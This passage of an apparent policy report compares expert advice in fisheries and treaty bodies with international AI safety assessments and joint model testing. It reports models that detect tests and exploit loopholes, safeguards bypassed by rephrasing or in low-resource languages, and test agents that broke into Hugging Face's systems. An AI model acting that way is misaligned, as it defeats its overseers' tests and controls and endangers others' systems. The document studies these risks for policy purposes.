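Still, the law may have helped. The share of catch limits set above scientific advice had barely changed in fifteen years, then fell to about half by 2019. But some fish stocks were also recovering, which makes advice easier to follow, and there is no similar group of fisheries without the deadline for comparison.

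The United Kingdom has negotiated its own catch limits since leaving the EU. In a report for the British government, *Assessing the sustainability of fisheries catch limits negotiated by the UK*, Gilmour and Bell (2026) judged 31 of 79 limits for 2026 to be in line with scientific advice, down from 36 a year earlier. Some limits that respect the advice still fail their test because boats have repeatedly caught more than the scientists recommended.

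Data quality also seems to matter. When scientists had enough data to estimate the maximum sustainable yield, 28 of 59 limits passed, compared with only 3 of 20 when they had less data and gave precautionary advice instead. The two groups contain different fish, so weaker data may not fully explain the difference. Most advice about AI risk resembles the precautionary kind.

Official figures can look much better. The European Commission's *EU Fisheries Ministers Agree on Fishing Opportunities for 2026* puts 81 per cent of Atlantic catch limits at sustainable levels, but the figure covers only stocks that the EU manages itself. The EU and the UK agreed on another 95 limits for stocks they share, according to WeAreAquaculture's *European fisheries ministers strike deal on 2026 catch limits*.

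Sharing a fish stock with outsiders makes restraint harder. In November 2025, the EU proposed a mackerel limit that followed scientific advice, but most members of the regional fisheries commission opposed it (European Commission, *North-East Atlantic fisheries sway over serious disagreements on sustainable fishing*, 2025). The members did not agree on any limit for 2026. In December, the European Commission (2025) announced that the EU had set itself a provisional quota that followed the advice. However, EU boats compete for the same fish as fleets that have made no such promise.

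Ministers who set catch limits above the scientific advice haven't always ignored it. Boats fishing for a healthy stock also catch some fish from depleted ones. Scientists sometimes advise a limit of zero for a depleted stock, but following that advice may mean closing the healthy fishery too, so ministers allow a small by-catch. Negotiators also say they weigh jobs and income. An agreed record published by the Scottish Government lists "long-term and short-term socio-economic considerations" among the relevant factors.

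Following the advice doesn't guarantee a good result either. GEOMAR's *Why Europe's Fisheries Management Needs a Rethink* (2025) describes an article in *Science* whose authors argue that official assessments systematically overestimate the size of fish stocks. If they are right, even a catch limit set at the recommended level can be too high. They want an institution independent of national interests to set quotas. A reply by Zimmermann, Kraus and Kempf, *Has European fisheries management systematically failed?* (2025), points out that this criticism extends to ICES and the national research institutes, and calls the article an opinion piece.

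### Votes on drugs and chemicals

Other expert committees recommend adding substances to treaties. The World Health Organization's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence does this for two UN drug treaties, and the 53 countries on the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs vote on its recommendations. The committee usually meets in October, and the Commission votes the following March.

The Commission accepts most of the committee's recommendations. In March 2025, it agreed to control all six substances the committee had proposed, including four synthetic opioids. Cannabis was far more divisive. The committee completed six recommendations on cannabis in November 2018, but governments put off the vote until December 2020, when the Commission adopted only one. It voted 27 to 25 to remove cannabis from a category for especially dangerous drugs with little medical value.

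Decisions on chemicals take longer. Under the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on toxic chemicals that persist in the environment, a government proposes a chemical. A committee of 31 experts then reviews it in three stages, checking whether it meets the treaty's criteria, assessing the risk, and comparing ways of controlling it. The treaty's members, who normally meet every two years, make the final decision. For example, the EU proposed the pesticide chlorpyrifos in 2021, and the members listed it in 2025.

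By then, the treaty's members had listed all 25 chemicals that the committee had ever recommended, often with exemptions for particular uses. This record is less impressive than it looks, because governments choose which chemicals to propose and appoint the experts who review them. Opponents can therefore slow a proposal before it becomes a recommendation. In 2006, the EU proposed listing short-chain chlorinated paraffins, which industry uses in metalworking fluids and plastics. The committee took ten years to recommend the listing, and the treaty's members agreed within a year.

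Experts may also avoid proposals that they expect to fail. Suppose 20 chemicals deserve a ban but governments would accept only ten. A committee that recommends just those ten has an acceptance rate of 100 per cent, although the other ten are still not banned. The EU's AI panel could likewise achieve a perfect record by sending an alert only when it was sure that the AI Office would act. ICES is less able to do this because it has to advise on many of the same fish stocks every year, however unwelcome the advice.

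Voting rules also affect whether officials follow expert advice. Members of the Stockholm Convention can list a chemical by a three-quarters majority if they fail to reach consensus. The Rotterdam Convention only requires exporters to obtain a country's informed consent before shipping listed chemicals, but its members can list a chemical only by consensus. They first considered listing chrysotile asbestos in 2006, on their experts' recommendation, and a few countries were still blocking it in 2025.

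| Advice | Who decides | How often the decision matched | Usual time from advice to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICES on EU catch limits, 2001–2015 | EU ministers | About 3 in 10 | Months |
| ICES on EU catch limits for 2020 | EU ministers | 68 of 136 | Months |
| ICES on limits negotiated by the UK for 2026 | The UK and its neighbours | 31 of 79, on a stricter test | Months |
| WHO committee on drugs | UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs | Usually, but 1 of 6 on cannabis | About five months; two years for cannabis |
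| Stockholm Convention committee | The treaty's members | 25 of 25 by 2025 | Under two years, after a review that usually takes three or more |

None of these rates measures influence directly. A government may accept a recommendation because it had already decided to do the same thing, and a minister who exceeds the recommended level by 5 per cent might have exceeded it by 40 per cent without the advice.

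### Giving research to officials

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, avoided this problem by working with Brazil's national confederation of municipalities. At its 2016 convention for incoming mayors, they invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. A presenter described several trials in which such letters had increased tax payments, and the mayors received a short written summary. About 38 per cent of those invited attended.

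Interviewers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had received an invitation. Among municipalities whose mayors received no invitation, 32 per cent used tax reminders. Attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 21 points.

That estimate applies to mayors who attended because they were invited. Most invited mayors did not attend, so sending an invitation raised the use of reminders by only about 4 percentage points on average. A published scientific report is more like the invitation than the session, because officials don't have to read it.

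Hjort and colleagues chose the letters partly because they are cheap, easy to introduce and politically safe. They also could not rule out that a recommendation without any evidence would have worked as well. But the session had a lasting effect. More than a year later, both the mayors and their tax officials, who had not attended, gave more accurate estimates of how well the letters work.

In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues offered 764 municipal officials the results of studies on early childhood programmes. The officials gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to see a result, and they generally moved their estimates towards it. They gave more weight to larger studies, though probably not as much as the statistics justified. About a quarter did not change their estimates.

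Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, looked more closely at how people combine new evidence with what they already think. They surveyed 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff who run aid programmes. Participants estimated how much a programme would raise school enrolment and how sure they were, saw invented results from two studies, and then gave a new estimate. The change can be written as

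new estimate = old estimate + k × (new evidence − old estimate).

Someone who ignores the evidence has a k of 0, and someone who adopts it completely has a k of 1. A careful reader would use a higher k when the evidence is more precise.

Vivalt and Coville randomly varied whether the results were better or worse than a participant had expected. Better-than-expected results roughly doubled the odds that a participant would move their estimate more than halfway towards the new evidence. Participants also seemed to pay too little attention to how uncertain the results were, although this finding was less consistent. In a simulation with six studies, the two biases together led a typical participant to expect an effect of 4.5 percentage points, whereas someone without them would have expected 4.1. The participant's range of likely values was also 31 per cent narrower than it should have been.

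The bias towards good news could weaken the effect of a warning about an AI model. In the worked example from the theory section, a company tests its model only if it puts the chance of danger above about 15 per cent. Suppose its managers start at 10 per cent and a scientific body tells them 20. With a k of 0.6, they move to 16 per cent and run the test. If they discount the finding because it is unwelcome and k falls to 0.4, they move only to 14 per cent and release the model without testing it. However, Hjort and colleagues looked for the same bias among Brazilian officials and did not find it, so it may depend on the people or on how researchers present the evidence.

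In Vivalt and Coville's study, people responded more sensibly to how precise a result was when they saw the number of participants instead of a statistical range. A scientific body could similarly report how many times it had tested a model and how often the model had failed.

Vivalt and Coville also asked 308 participants to divide real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and promised to carry out one person's choice. Participants gave cash transfers about 7 percentage points more of the budget when the estimated benefits were larger, and about 8 points less when the estimates were highly uncertain. They moved most of the money taken from cash transfers to further research. People deciding about an AI model might also ask for more research when the evidence is uncertain, but this delays a release only if the company has to wait for the results.

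### Public warnings about climate change and AI

Scientific bodies can also try to influence governments through voters. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, tested two messages on 10,527 people. One group read that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. A second group also read that 88 per cent agree that climate change is a crisis, and a control group read neither message.

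The table gives the effects of the 97 per cent message in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. An effect of 0.47 means that a typical person who read the message gave a higher answer than about 68 per cent of the control group, compared with 50 per cent if the message had no effect.

| What people were asked about | Effect |
|---|---|
| How many scientists agree | 0.47 |
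| Whether humans are the main cause | 0.10 |
| Whether climate change is real | 0.06 |
| How worried they are | 0.05 |
| Whether they support public action | 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero |

Participants learned what scientists think, but this had almost no effect on whether they wanted governments to act. They saw one message and answered immediately, so the experiment can't measure what years of repeated reports might do. They had also joined online and were mostly graduates who already put the scientific consensus at about 85 per cent, which left little room for change.

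The statement about a crisis did not increase belief, worry or support for action. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that 88 per cent agreement may have been too low to convince people, or that participants already knew roughly how high it was. If the level of agreement was the reason, a similar message about AI would be harder to make convincing, because AI researchers disagree much more about the dangers.

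Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias. Participants still worried more about the present harms.

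This is useful evidence that dramatic warnings don't draw attention away from everyday problems. But reading a headline is different from receiving a scientific panel's finding, and the climate results suggest that concerned people won't necessarily support a delay.

### How far the results apply to AI companies

These studies tested governments and voters, not companies. Mayors gain tax revenue at little cost by sending reminder letters, but a company that delays a launch may lose customers to a rival. Fishing quotas are a better guide to expensive decisions, and ministers followed the advice on quotas least when it called for large cuts. Unlike AI companies, those ministers also had to answer to voters and, from 2013, faced a legal deadline for ending overfishing.

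But a company's managers may understand a technical finding better than a mayor or minister would, and can act on it the same day. We can't determine the net effect of these differences from the fisheries figures or the experiments with officials.

The results apply more directly to officials who oversee companies, particularly when the next step is as easy as asking a developer for its test results. Ordering a model off the market is more like cutting a fishing quota, because the losses are immediate and the people who bear them will object.

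The fishing data also suggest that measures of influence over releases should include partial compliance. Counting only how often ministers obeyed ICES would have missed the fall in the excess from 33 to 7 per cent. Counting only full compliance by AI companies would miss a company that responded to a warning by keeping its launch date but restricting who could use the model, or by waiting two weeks when the scientists wanted two months.

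Hjort and colleagues' experiment would be difficult to repeat with AI companies. With 1,818 mayors, it could only just detect an effect of 10 percentage points, and only a handful of companies build frontier models. A testing institute could send its findings early to some developers, chosen at random, and compare their actions with those of the other developers, but it would need many launches to learn much. It would also have to withhold warnings about possibly dangerous models from the other developers, which would be hard to justify.

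## Expert assessments of AI: how the reports are written, what they say and what followed

Scientists have published major assessments of AI since 2024. The main ones are the International AI Safety Report and the reports of the UN's scientific panel. Even without an experiment on companies, researchers can check who wrote these assessments, what they found and who used them.

### How the International AI Safety Report is made

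In November 2023, the British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The governments that attended commissioned a report on the state of the science, with Bengio as chair. The UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* (2024) named 32 advisers from the invited countries, the EU and the UN, and set out guiding principles that drew on the practice of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. The writers published an interim version in May 2024, shortly before a second summit in Seoul, and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

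*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was written. A team of more than 30 people writes the drafts, and outside specialists comment on the early ones. A combined draft then goes to the government-nominated advisers, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of companies and civil society. The writers decide which comments to accept. The government nominees give only technical feedback and cannot veto a finding, and the chair has final responsibility for the text.

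Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 edition. This let them correct mistakes about their own models, but also argue for gentler wording. The British government's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, an AI institute in Montreal where Bengio works. The writers have independent control of the content but rely on a government for much of their support.

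Bengio and his team have also tried to shorten the wait between editions. They issued two updates in autumn 2025, and the later one, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), covered technical safeguards and risk management. For the 2026 edition, they dropped subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright to concentrate on risks from the most capable models, partly because the UN's panel would cover the broader ones. Pouget and colleagues had proposed a similar division of labour in 2024.

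The United States supported the first edition but declined to support the second, as Bengio confirmed. The 2026 edition lists nominees from 29 countries, including China but not the United States, although researchers at Stanford, Harvard and Princeton helped write it. Most frontier companies are American, and their government has not endorsed the process that produced the findings, though its absence does not make the findings less accurate.

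### What the 2026 edition found about tests and safeguards

Bengio and colleagues concluded that reliable safety testing before release had become harder. Models more often detected that they were being tested and found loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. Even without these problems, pre-release test results did not reliably predict how useful or risky a model would be in practice. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap".

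Safeguards had improved, but people could still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Bengio and colleagues described using several safeguards together, so that one can catch what another misses. They also wrote that safeguards are easier to remove from models with published weights.

The reports' account of biological risks is the part most relevant to model releases. In 2025, several companies tested new models and could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They still released the models, but added safeguards because of this uncertainty. The tests were the companies' own, and no international assessment prompted them.

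In the same year, 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. Most of these plans were voluntary.

The 2026 edition came out in February and covers evidence published before December 2025, some of which dated quickly. It judged that the systems of the time were not capable enough to escape human control in a way that left no clear means of regaining it. A few months later, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. People stopped them, so the judgement may still have been correct. But an official who read only the report would not have known how well agents could already get around restrictions.

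### The UN Panel's appointment and first report

The Secretary-General chose 40 candidates for the UN's panel from more than 2,600 applicants. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the American representative asked for the vote and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Uruguay, speaking for a large group of developing countries, regretted that there had to be a vote.

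The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March and published its preliminary report on 1 July. Its forty members, who had mostly not worked together before, had four months to cover topics from farming to loss of control. The Panel describes the result as a "broad consensus", which means no member has to agree with every point.

Like Bengio's other team, the Panel found that capabilities were improving faster than anyone's ability to measure them. It paid particular attention to who does the measuring. Companies design most of the tests for their own models and set their own thresholds for holding a model back. No outsider routinely checks whether a company has set a sensible threshold or kept to it. The Panel contrasted this with medicines and aircraft, which independent assessors examine.

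The Panel also wrote that evaluators should test the whole system people will use, including its tools and surroundings, because testing the model alone can miss risks. A model that passes a test in isolation might behave differently once a customer connects it to email and a bank account. This matters for anyone setting a baseline, because one model can be part of thousands of products. Evaluators would also have to keep measuring after launch, and the Panel found no common standard for analysing how people use AI while protecting their privacy.

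The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to codes of ethics, but found little evidence about how well they work. Its mandate did not allow it to recommend delaying releases, and with so little evidence it could not have told governments whether a delay would reduce harm.

Some of the people who presented the report were blunter than its text. In the press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, warned that "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits". Secretary-General António Guterres urged leaders to act "together, and without delay". An official who heard only these statements could easily mistake them for findings of the whole Panel.

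Governments had five days to read the report before they met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. That was too little time for most ministries to work out a position on it. More than 30 members of the Panel were due to attend, so delegates could at least question them directly. The second Dialogue is scheduled for May 2027, according to the Panel's web page for its *Preliminary Report*, and the next annual report will inform it.

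### The briefs

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September, about two months after the Hugging Face break-in it covers. Panel members drew on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by METR and wider research. They concluded that more capable systems can be better at finding loopholes and concealing what they do. They also pointed out that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern, which is an argument for reporting incidents internationally.

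The Panel gave no probability or date for a serious loss of control. This was probably honest, but it makes the brief less useful to someone deciding about a release. A manager who put the chance of danger at 10 per cent could read the brief and still not know whether to raise that estimate to 11 or 20 per cent, and therefore whether a test was worth the delay.

The brief describes how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle failures. It makes no recommendations, leaving decision-makers to choose among the options. The Panel used stronger language in the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), writing that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

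A second brief followed in November. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* covers the skills, data and institutions that countries need to benefit from AI. China had asked the Panel to treat this as a "core issue" when the General Assembly appointed the members, and many developing countries had similar priorities. The Panel could have chosen the subject without that request, but the choice is a reminder that most UN members see more urgent problems with AI than the release dates of frontier models.

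In its second brief, the Panel found that people can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. It suggested that countries could use tests developed with native speakers to check how well a system works locally. A company that tests its safeguards mainly in English could therefore launch a model that is less safe in Tigrinya or Hausa. Local tests might reveal this before the launch if the company agreed to use them.

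### What the climate panel does differently

The IPCC, which governments founded in 1988, is the usual model for a body of this kind. Its authors review published research and send drafts to outside experts and governments. Scientists are present when government delegates go through the summary for policymakers, to make sure the wording still matches the evidence. Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, says that a full cycle takes six to seven years and that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political.

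The IPCC's reports receive far more checking than any assessment of AI does. For its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors dealt with more than 78,000 comments.

| Assessment | Time taken | Reviewers | Who approves the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC assessment | Six to seven years for a full cycle | Outside experts and governments | Governments, line by line for the summary |
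| International AI Safety Report | About a year between editions | Outside experts, government nominees, companies and civil society | The chair and the writers |
| UN Panel's preliminary report | Four months from the first meeting | The Panel decides | The Panel, by broad consensus |
| UN Panel's brief on AI agents | About two months from the end of the incident | The Panel decides, with less scrutiny than for an annual report | The Panel |

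A climate assessment can remain useful for six years because the climate changes slowly, but AI changes too fast for that. The UN Panel reported in July that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, had reached 45 per cent. In November, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74 per cent with the help of tools. The results are not strictly comparable, but they give an idea of how fast a yearly report goes out of date. OpenAI alone launched several models between the Panel's preliminary report and the end of September.

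An annual report is better suited to facts that change more slowly, such as how companies set their thresholds, whether outsiders can check them and which kinds of safeguard tend to fail. Officials writing a law need this information, and it is still useful if the newest model in the report is six months old.

A brief can arrive while people are still deciding how to respond to an incident. The September brief came out before OpenAI's planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which no annual report would have done. But a mistake may get through, or a few members may choose an interpretation that the others would have questioned given more time. The Panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post corrected versions in the same place. Corrections can fix factual errors, but journalists and officials will mostly remember what they read on the first day.

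Long reviews do not catch every mistake. In 2007, the IPCC published a claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which had no good scientific basis. The IPCC did not withdraw the claim until January 2010. The error was in one of the long underlying reports, not in a summary that governments had approved.

The IPCC's 1.5°C report is also an example of what has to happen after an assessment. Governments asked for the report when they adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015. The IPCC published it in October 2018, and the British government then asked its own climate advisers whether to change the country's emissions target. They recommended net zero by 2050, and Parliament made that target law in June 2019. By contrast, the UN's AI panel chooses the subjects of its own briefs, and few countries have an official body like Britain's climate advisers to turn the science on AI into targets.

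### How far AI researchers agree

A scientific panel can report a consensus only if experts agree. The largest survey of AI researchers, by Katja Grace and colleagues, collected answers in late 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent.

These figures should be treated with caution. When the researchers asked another group about the same outcome, specifying that it resulted from humans' inability to control AI, the median was higher, at 10 per cent. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the answers depend partly on the wording and on who received each question. Only about 15 per cent of the people contacted took part.

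Grace and colleagues also asked respondents what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose a slower pace, 27 per cent the current one and 38 per cent a faster one. However, about 70 per cent wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research.

A later survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, had similar results. In its March 2025 report, 70 per cent of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, opposed halting research on human-level AI until people could fully control it. Both surveys came before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds. They also concern research and progress in general, so someone who opposes a halt might still support testing a particular model for another month.

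Experts agree more easily on what to study. In May 2026, Singapore hosted a meeting to update a list of research priorities that scientists first agreed on a year earlier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, and officials from the British, Japanese and Korean AI institutes.

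The priorities include tests that work even when a model can detect that it is being tested, and ways to check oversight when companies use AI to supervise other AI. For models with published weights, contributors want research on how to test for the worst misuse before release, including deliberate retraining for harm. They also suggest studying effects on mental health through gradual rollouts, as in clinical trials. If companies adopted these methods, some releases would take longer.

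The Singapore Consensus does not recommend that companies delay deployment. Casper and Mindermann describe it as a consensus on technical research, not a policy document, and point out that companies usually lose little by sharing such research with competitors. This helps explain why rivals could sign up to it. They would lose much more by delaying a launch, so their agreement on research does not mean that they would also agree to a slower pace.

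The International Dialogues on AI Safety have gone further. A group of prominent Chinese and Western scientists first met in Britain in October 2023, and Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao have been among the leading participants. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed five red lines. An AI system should not:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
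- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other lines

At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, the group called for companies to test their most powerful models internally and have outsiders evaluate them before deployment. The group can recommend such measures because it has no government mandate that bars it from doing so. Its members are self-selected and were already worried about advanced AI, so their agreement shows that scientists in both China and the West share this concern, but not that most researchers do.

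Many of the same people worked on these documents. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN Panel and sits on the Singapore meeting's steering committee. Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann also worked on the International AI Safety Report, and two of its senior advisers belong to the UN Panel. The Panel cites that report for several of its main points, including the evidence dilemma. The similar conclusions of the four documents are therefore much weaker evidence of a broad consensus than similar conclusions from four independent reviews would be.

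Members of these groups disagree more than their summaries suggest. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan all contributed to the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, they set out a position between preparing for superintelligence and defending the status quo. They expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will change more slowly and so determine when AI has its effects. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones.

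If Kapoor and his co-authors are right, a few weeks' difference in a release date matters less than what schools, hospitals and courts do over the following years. They call for institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. The scientists in Singapore took a similar view of resilience, making it a separate research area in 2026 because efforts to prevent harm had not been enough. People who disagree about how dangerous the next model will be can still agree to prepare hospitals and power companies for attacks that use it.

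### Criticism of the UN Panel

Several critics think the Panel blames machines for what companies do. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces official definitions of AI since 2019. The OECD's first definition referred to "human-defined objectives", a phrase it removed in 2023. The Panel's preliminary report describes AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning anyone who designs them. Salvaggio argues that this wording will influence policy. The concern seems reasonable, since the EU largely copied the OECD's definition into law.

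This criticism applies less to the rest of the preliminary report. The Panel noted how much private firms decide and wrote that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Salvaggio himself quotes a passage in which the Panel traces most harm to decisions about design and deployment. The Panel could meet his main objection by adding developers to its definition in the 2027 report.

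Salvaggio also thinks that warnings about catastrophe advertise the industry's products and crowd out questions about who controls them. In the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi described earlier, headlines about catastrophic risks did not make people less concerned about present harms, which partly answers this criticism. The experiments did not test whether such headlines make people more impressed by the companies.

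Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) made a similar case against the September brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating a scientific panel, so she was not opposed to the idea. The three argue that OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal and weak rules, and that the agents did what anyone should have expected. In their view, the Panel presented a company's failure as a technical mystery. They would rather hold companies liable, which can be done without settling how likely a catastrophe is.

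The Panel had anticipated some of this. It wrote that words such as "cheat" were shorthand for behaviour that follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". It also discussed civil liability but noted that courts might struggle to decide what caused a harm and what counts as reasonable care. In its press release, it called neglected cybersecurity the "immediate lesson" of the incident. Tucker and colleagues reply that the brief still focuses on the agents and often slips back into describing them as if they had motives.

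Both accounts of the incident can be true. Better security might have stopped these agents, and more capable agents might still get past it. Casper and Mindermann support the critics on one point. They found that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that companies need stronger incentives to use them. Liability has a practical advantage for releases because it can give a company a reason to test its model even if the company's estimate of the danger stays the same.

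Oweke raises a different problem. Four of the Panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, although governments from both richer and poorer countries wanted the Panel to be independent of the industry. Members have to disclose these interests, and four people cannot outvote the other 36, but in a group that works by broad consensus, a few determined members can often get a sentence softened. The EU's panel avoids the problem by excluding employees of AI providers.

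Outsiders could judge these members' influence more easily if they knew how the Panel reaches its conclusions. Governments decided the IPCC's rules on conflicts of interest and the approval of reports, but the resolution that created the UN's AI panel left such matters open. When the General Assembly appointed the members, Britain asked them to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the procedures. Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee because of reported links to a state-owned bank. In October, Tucker and colleagues still listed the Panel's opacity among their main complaints.

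The Panel says that neither governments nor the UN can change its findings. This protects it from outside pressure, but readers still cannot see how many members disagreed with a conclusion, or why. The Panel could fix this with little effort by publishing its rules and recording dissent in footnotes, as Morse and colleagues suggested for governments that lose a vote.

The Panel cannot regulate anything and is not supposed to recommend regulation, so the US representative's accusation that the UN was trying to "regulate or stifle" technology is weak as a description of the Panel's powers. Two Americans serve on it in a personal capacity. The objection matters more as a sign of what will happen to the Panel's findings. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI computing clusters, so the government best placed to slow an AI release voted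 against the Panel's appointment.

### Who has used the reports

Legislatures have used the International AI Safety Report as a reference. The House of Lords Library, which prepares briefings for members of the British Parliament, cited it on whether AI systems could undermine human oversight. Such citations help politicians start from the same facts, but they are not evidence that anyone voted differently.

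The clearest link between the International AI Safety Report and a law is in California. In its 2025 report on frontier AI, a California expert group quoted the international report on the risks of acting too early. State legislators then referred to the group's work in the opening findings of SB 53, the state's law on frontier models. The group used many other sources, so SB 53 might have looked the same without the international report. The law imposes no waiting period before deployment.

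The people who wrote the reports may have had more influence than the reports themselves. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, two of the lead writers of the California report, later helped write the 2026 edition of the international report. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Haas's account of expert networks would predict this pattern. The overlap makes it hard to separate a report's effect from that of its authors.

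Companies made their most relevant promise at the Seoul summit in May 2024, when sixteen of them agreed to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The interim version of the International AI Safety Report had come out only days before. Negotiations over the promise must have begun earlier, so the published report is unlikely to have caused it. The summit gave governments a deadline for both the report and the promise.

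Information has mostly travelled from companies to scientists. The UN Panel relied on the published frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for its account of how developers restrict risky models. Researchers then cite these assessments. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for example, refers to both the International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel's preliminary report. A claim that began in a company's own document can therefore look better established than it is when an official reads it in a third report.

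Governments have given the UN Panel their attention. The General Assembly held an informal briefing on the Panel's work on 19 June, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). On 23 September, two days after the brief on AI agents came out, Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security. But no government has publicly credited the Panel with a decision to hold back a model.

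OpenAI and Anthropic did not credit the assessments either when they explained their delays in autumn 2026. Staff at both companies may well have read the reports, and both companies had reviewed a draft of one. But the companies also had test results for their own unreleased models, which the scientists writing the assessments had no right to see.

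## Joint tests and common measures of AI capability

A company's test result means little to outsiders who don't know how the testers got it. The same model can do better or worse depending on the wording of a question, the language, the tools available and who or what grades the answers. Scientists have to agree on how to measure models before they can compare them against a shared baseline.

### How two institutes can disagree about one model

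Suppose a government wants companies to hold back any model that solves at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks. One model solves 40 of the tasks every time, has an even chance of solving each of another 16 on any attempt, and never solves the other 44. An institute that allows one attempt per task finds that the model solves 48 on average. A second institute allows three attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them works, which gives an average of 54. Both results are correct, but only the second is above the government's threshold for holding the model back.

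The institutes could disagree even if they both allowed one attempt. The model's results on the 16 uncertain tasks vary by chance, so it reaches 50 in about 23 per cent of runs. If each institute ran the test once, their results would fall on opposite sides of the threshold about 35 per cent of the time. They could mostly avoid this by repeating the test and averaging the results.

The choice of tasks also adds error. If the 100 tasks are a random sample of the hacking tasks that matter, a score near 50 could be wrong by about 10 points in either direction. Reducing that margin to 3 points would take about 1,070 tasks.

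Institutes can also get similar scores even when their methods differ. If the second institute's automatic grader wrongly rejected every correct answer on a tenth of the tasks, the institute's average would fall from 54 to about 49, and the two institutes would seem to agree.

Test results for agents are particularly sensitive to the set-up. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives separate forecasts for agents with a basic set-up and for agents with better prompts, tools and surrounding software. An institute with little time to adapt its set-up to a new model may underestimate what a determined user could get the model to do.

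### The joint testing exercises

The international network of AI institutes has run joint tests partly to find such differences. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot in November 2024. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, answering from a given text without inventing facts, and performance in several languages. Small differences in method affected the results.

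In the second exercise, held in February 2025, the institutes tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. The institutes gave two models with published weights more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including French, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards.

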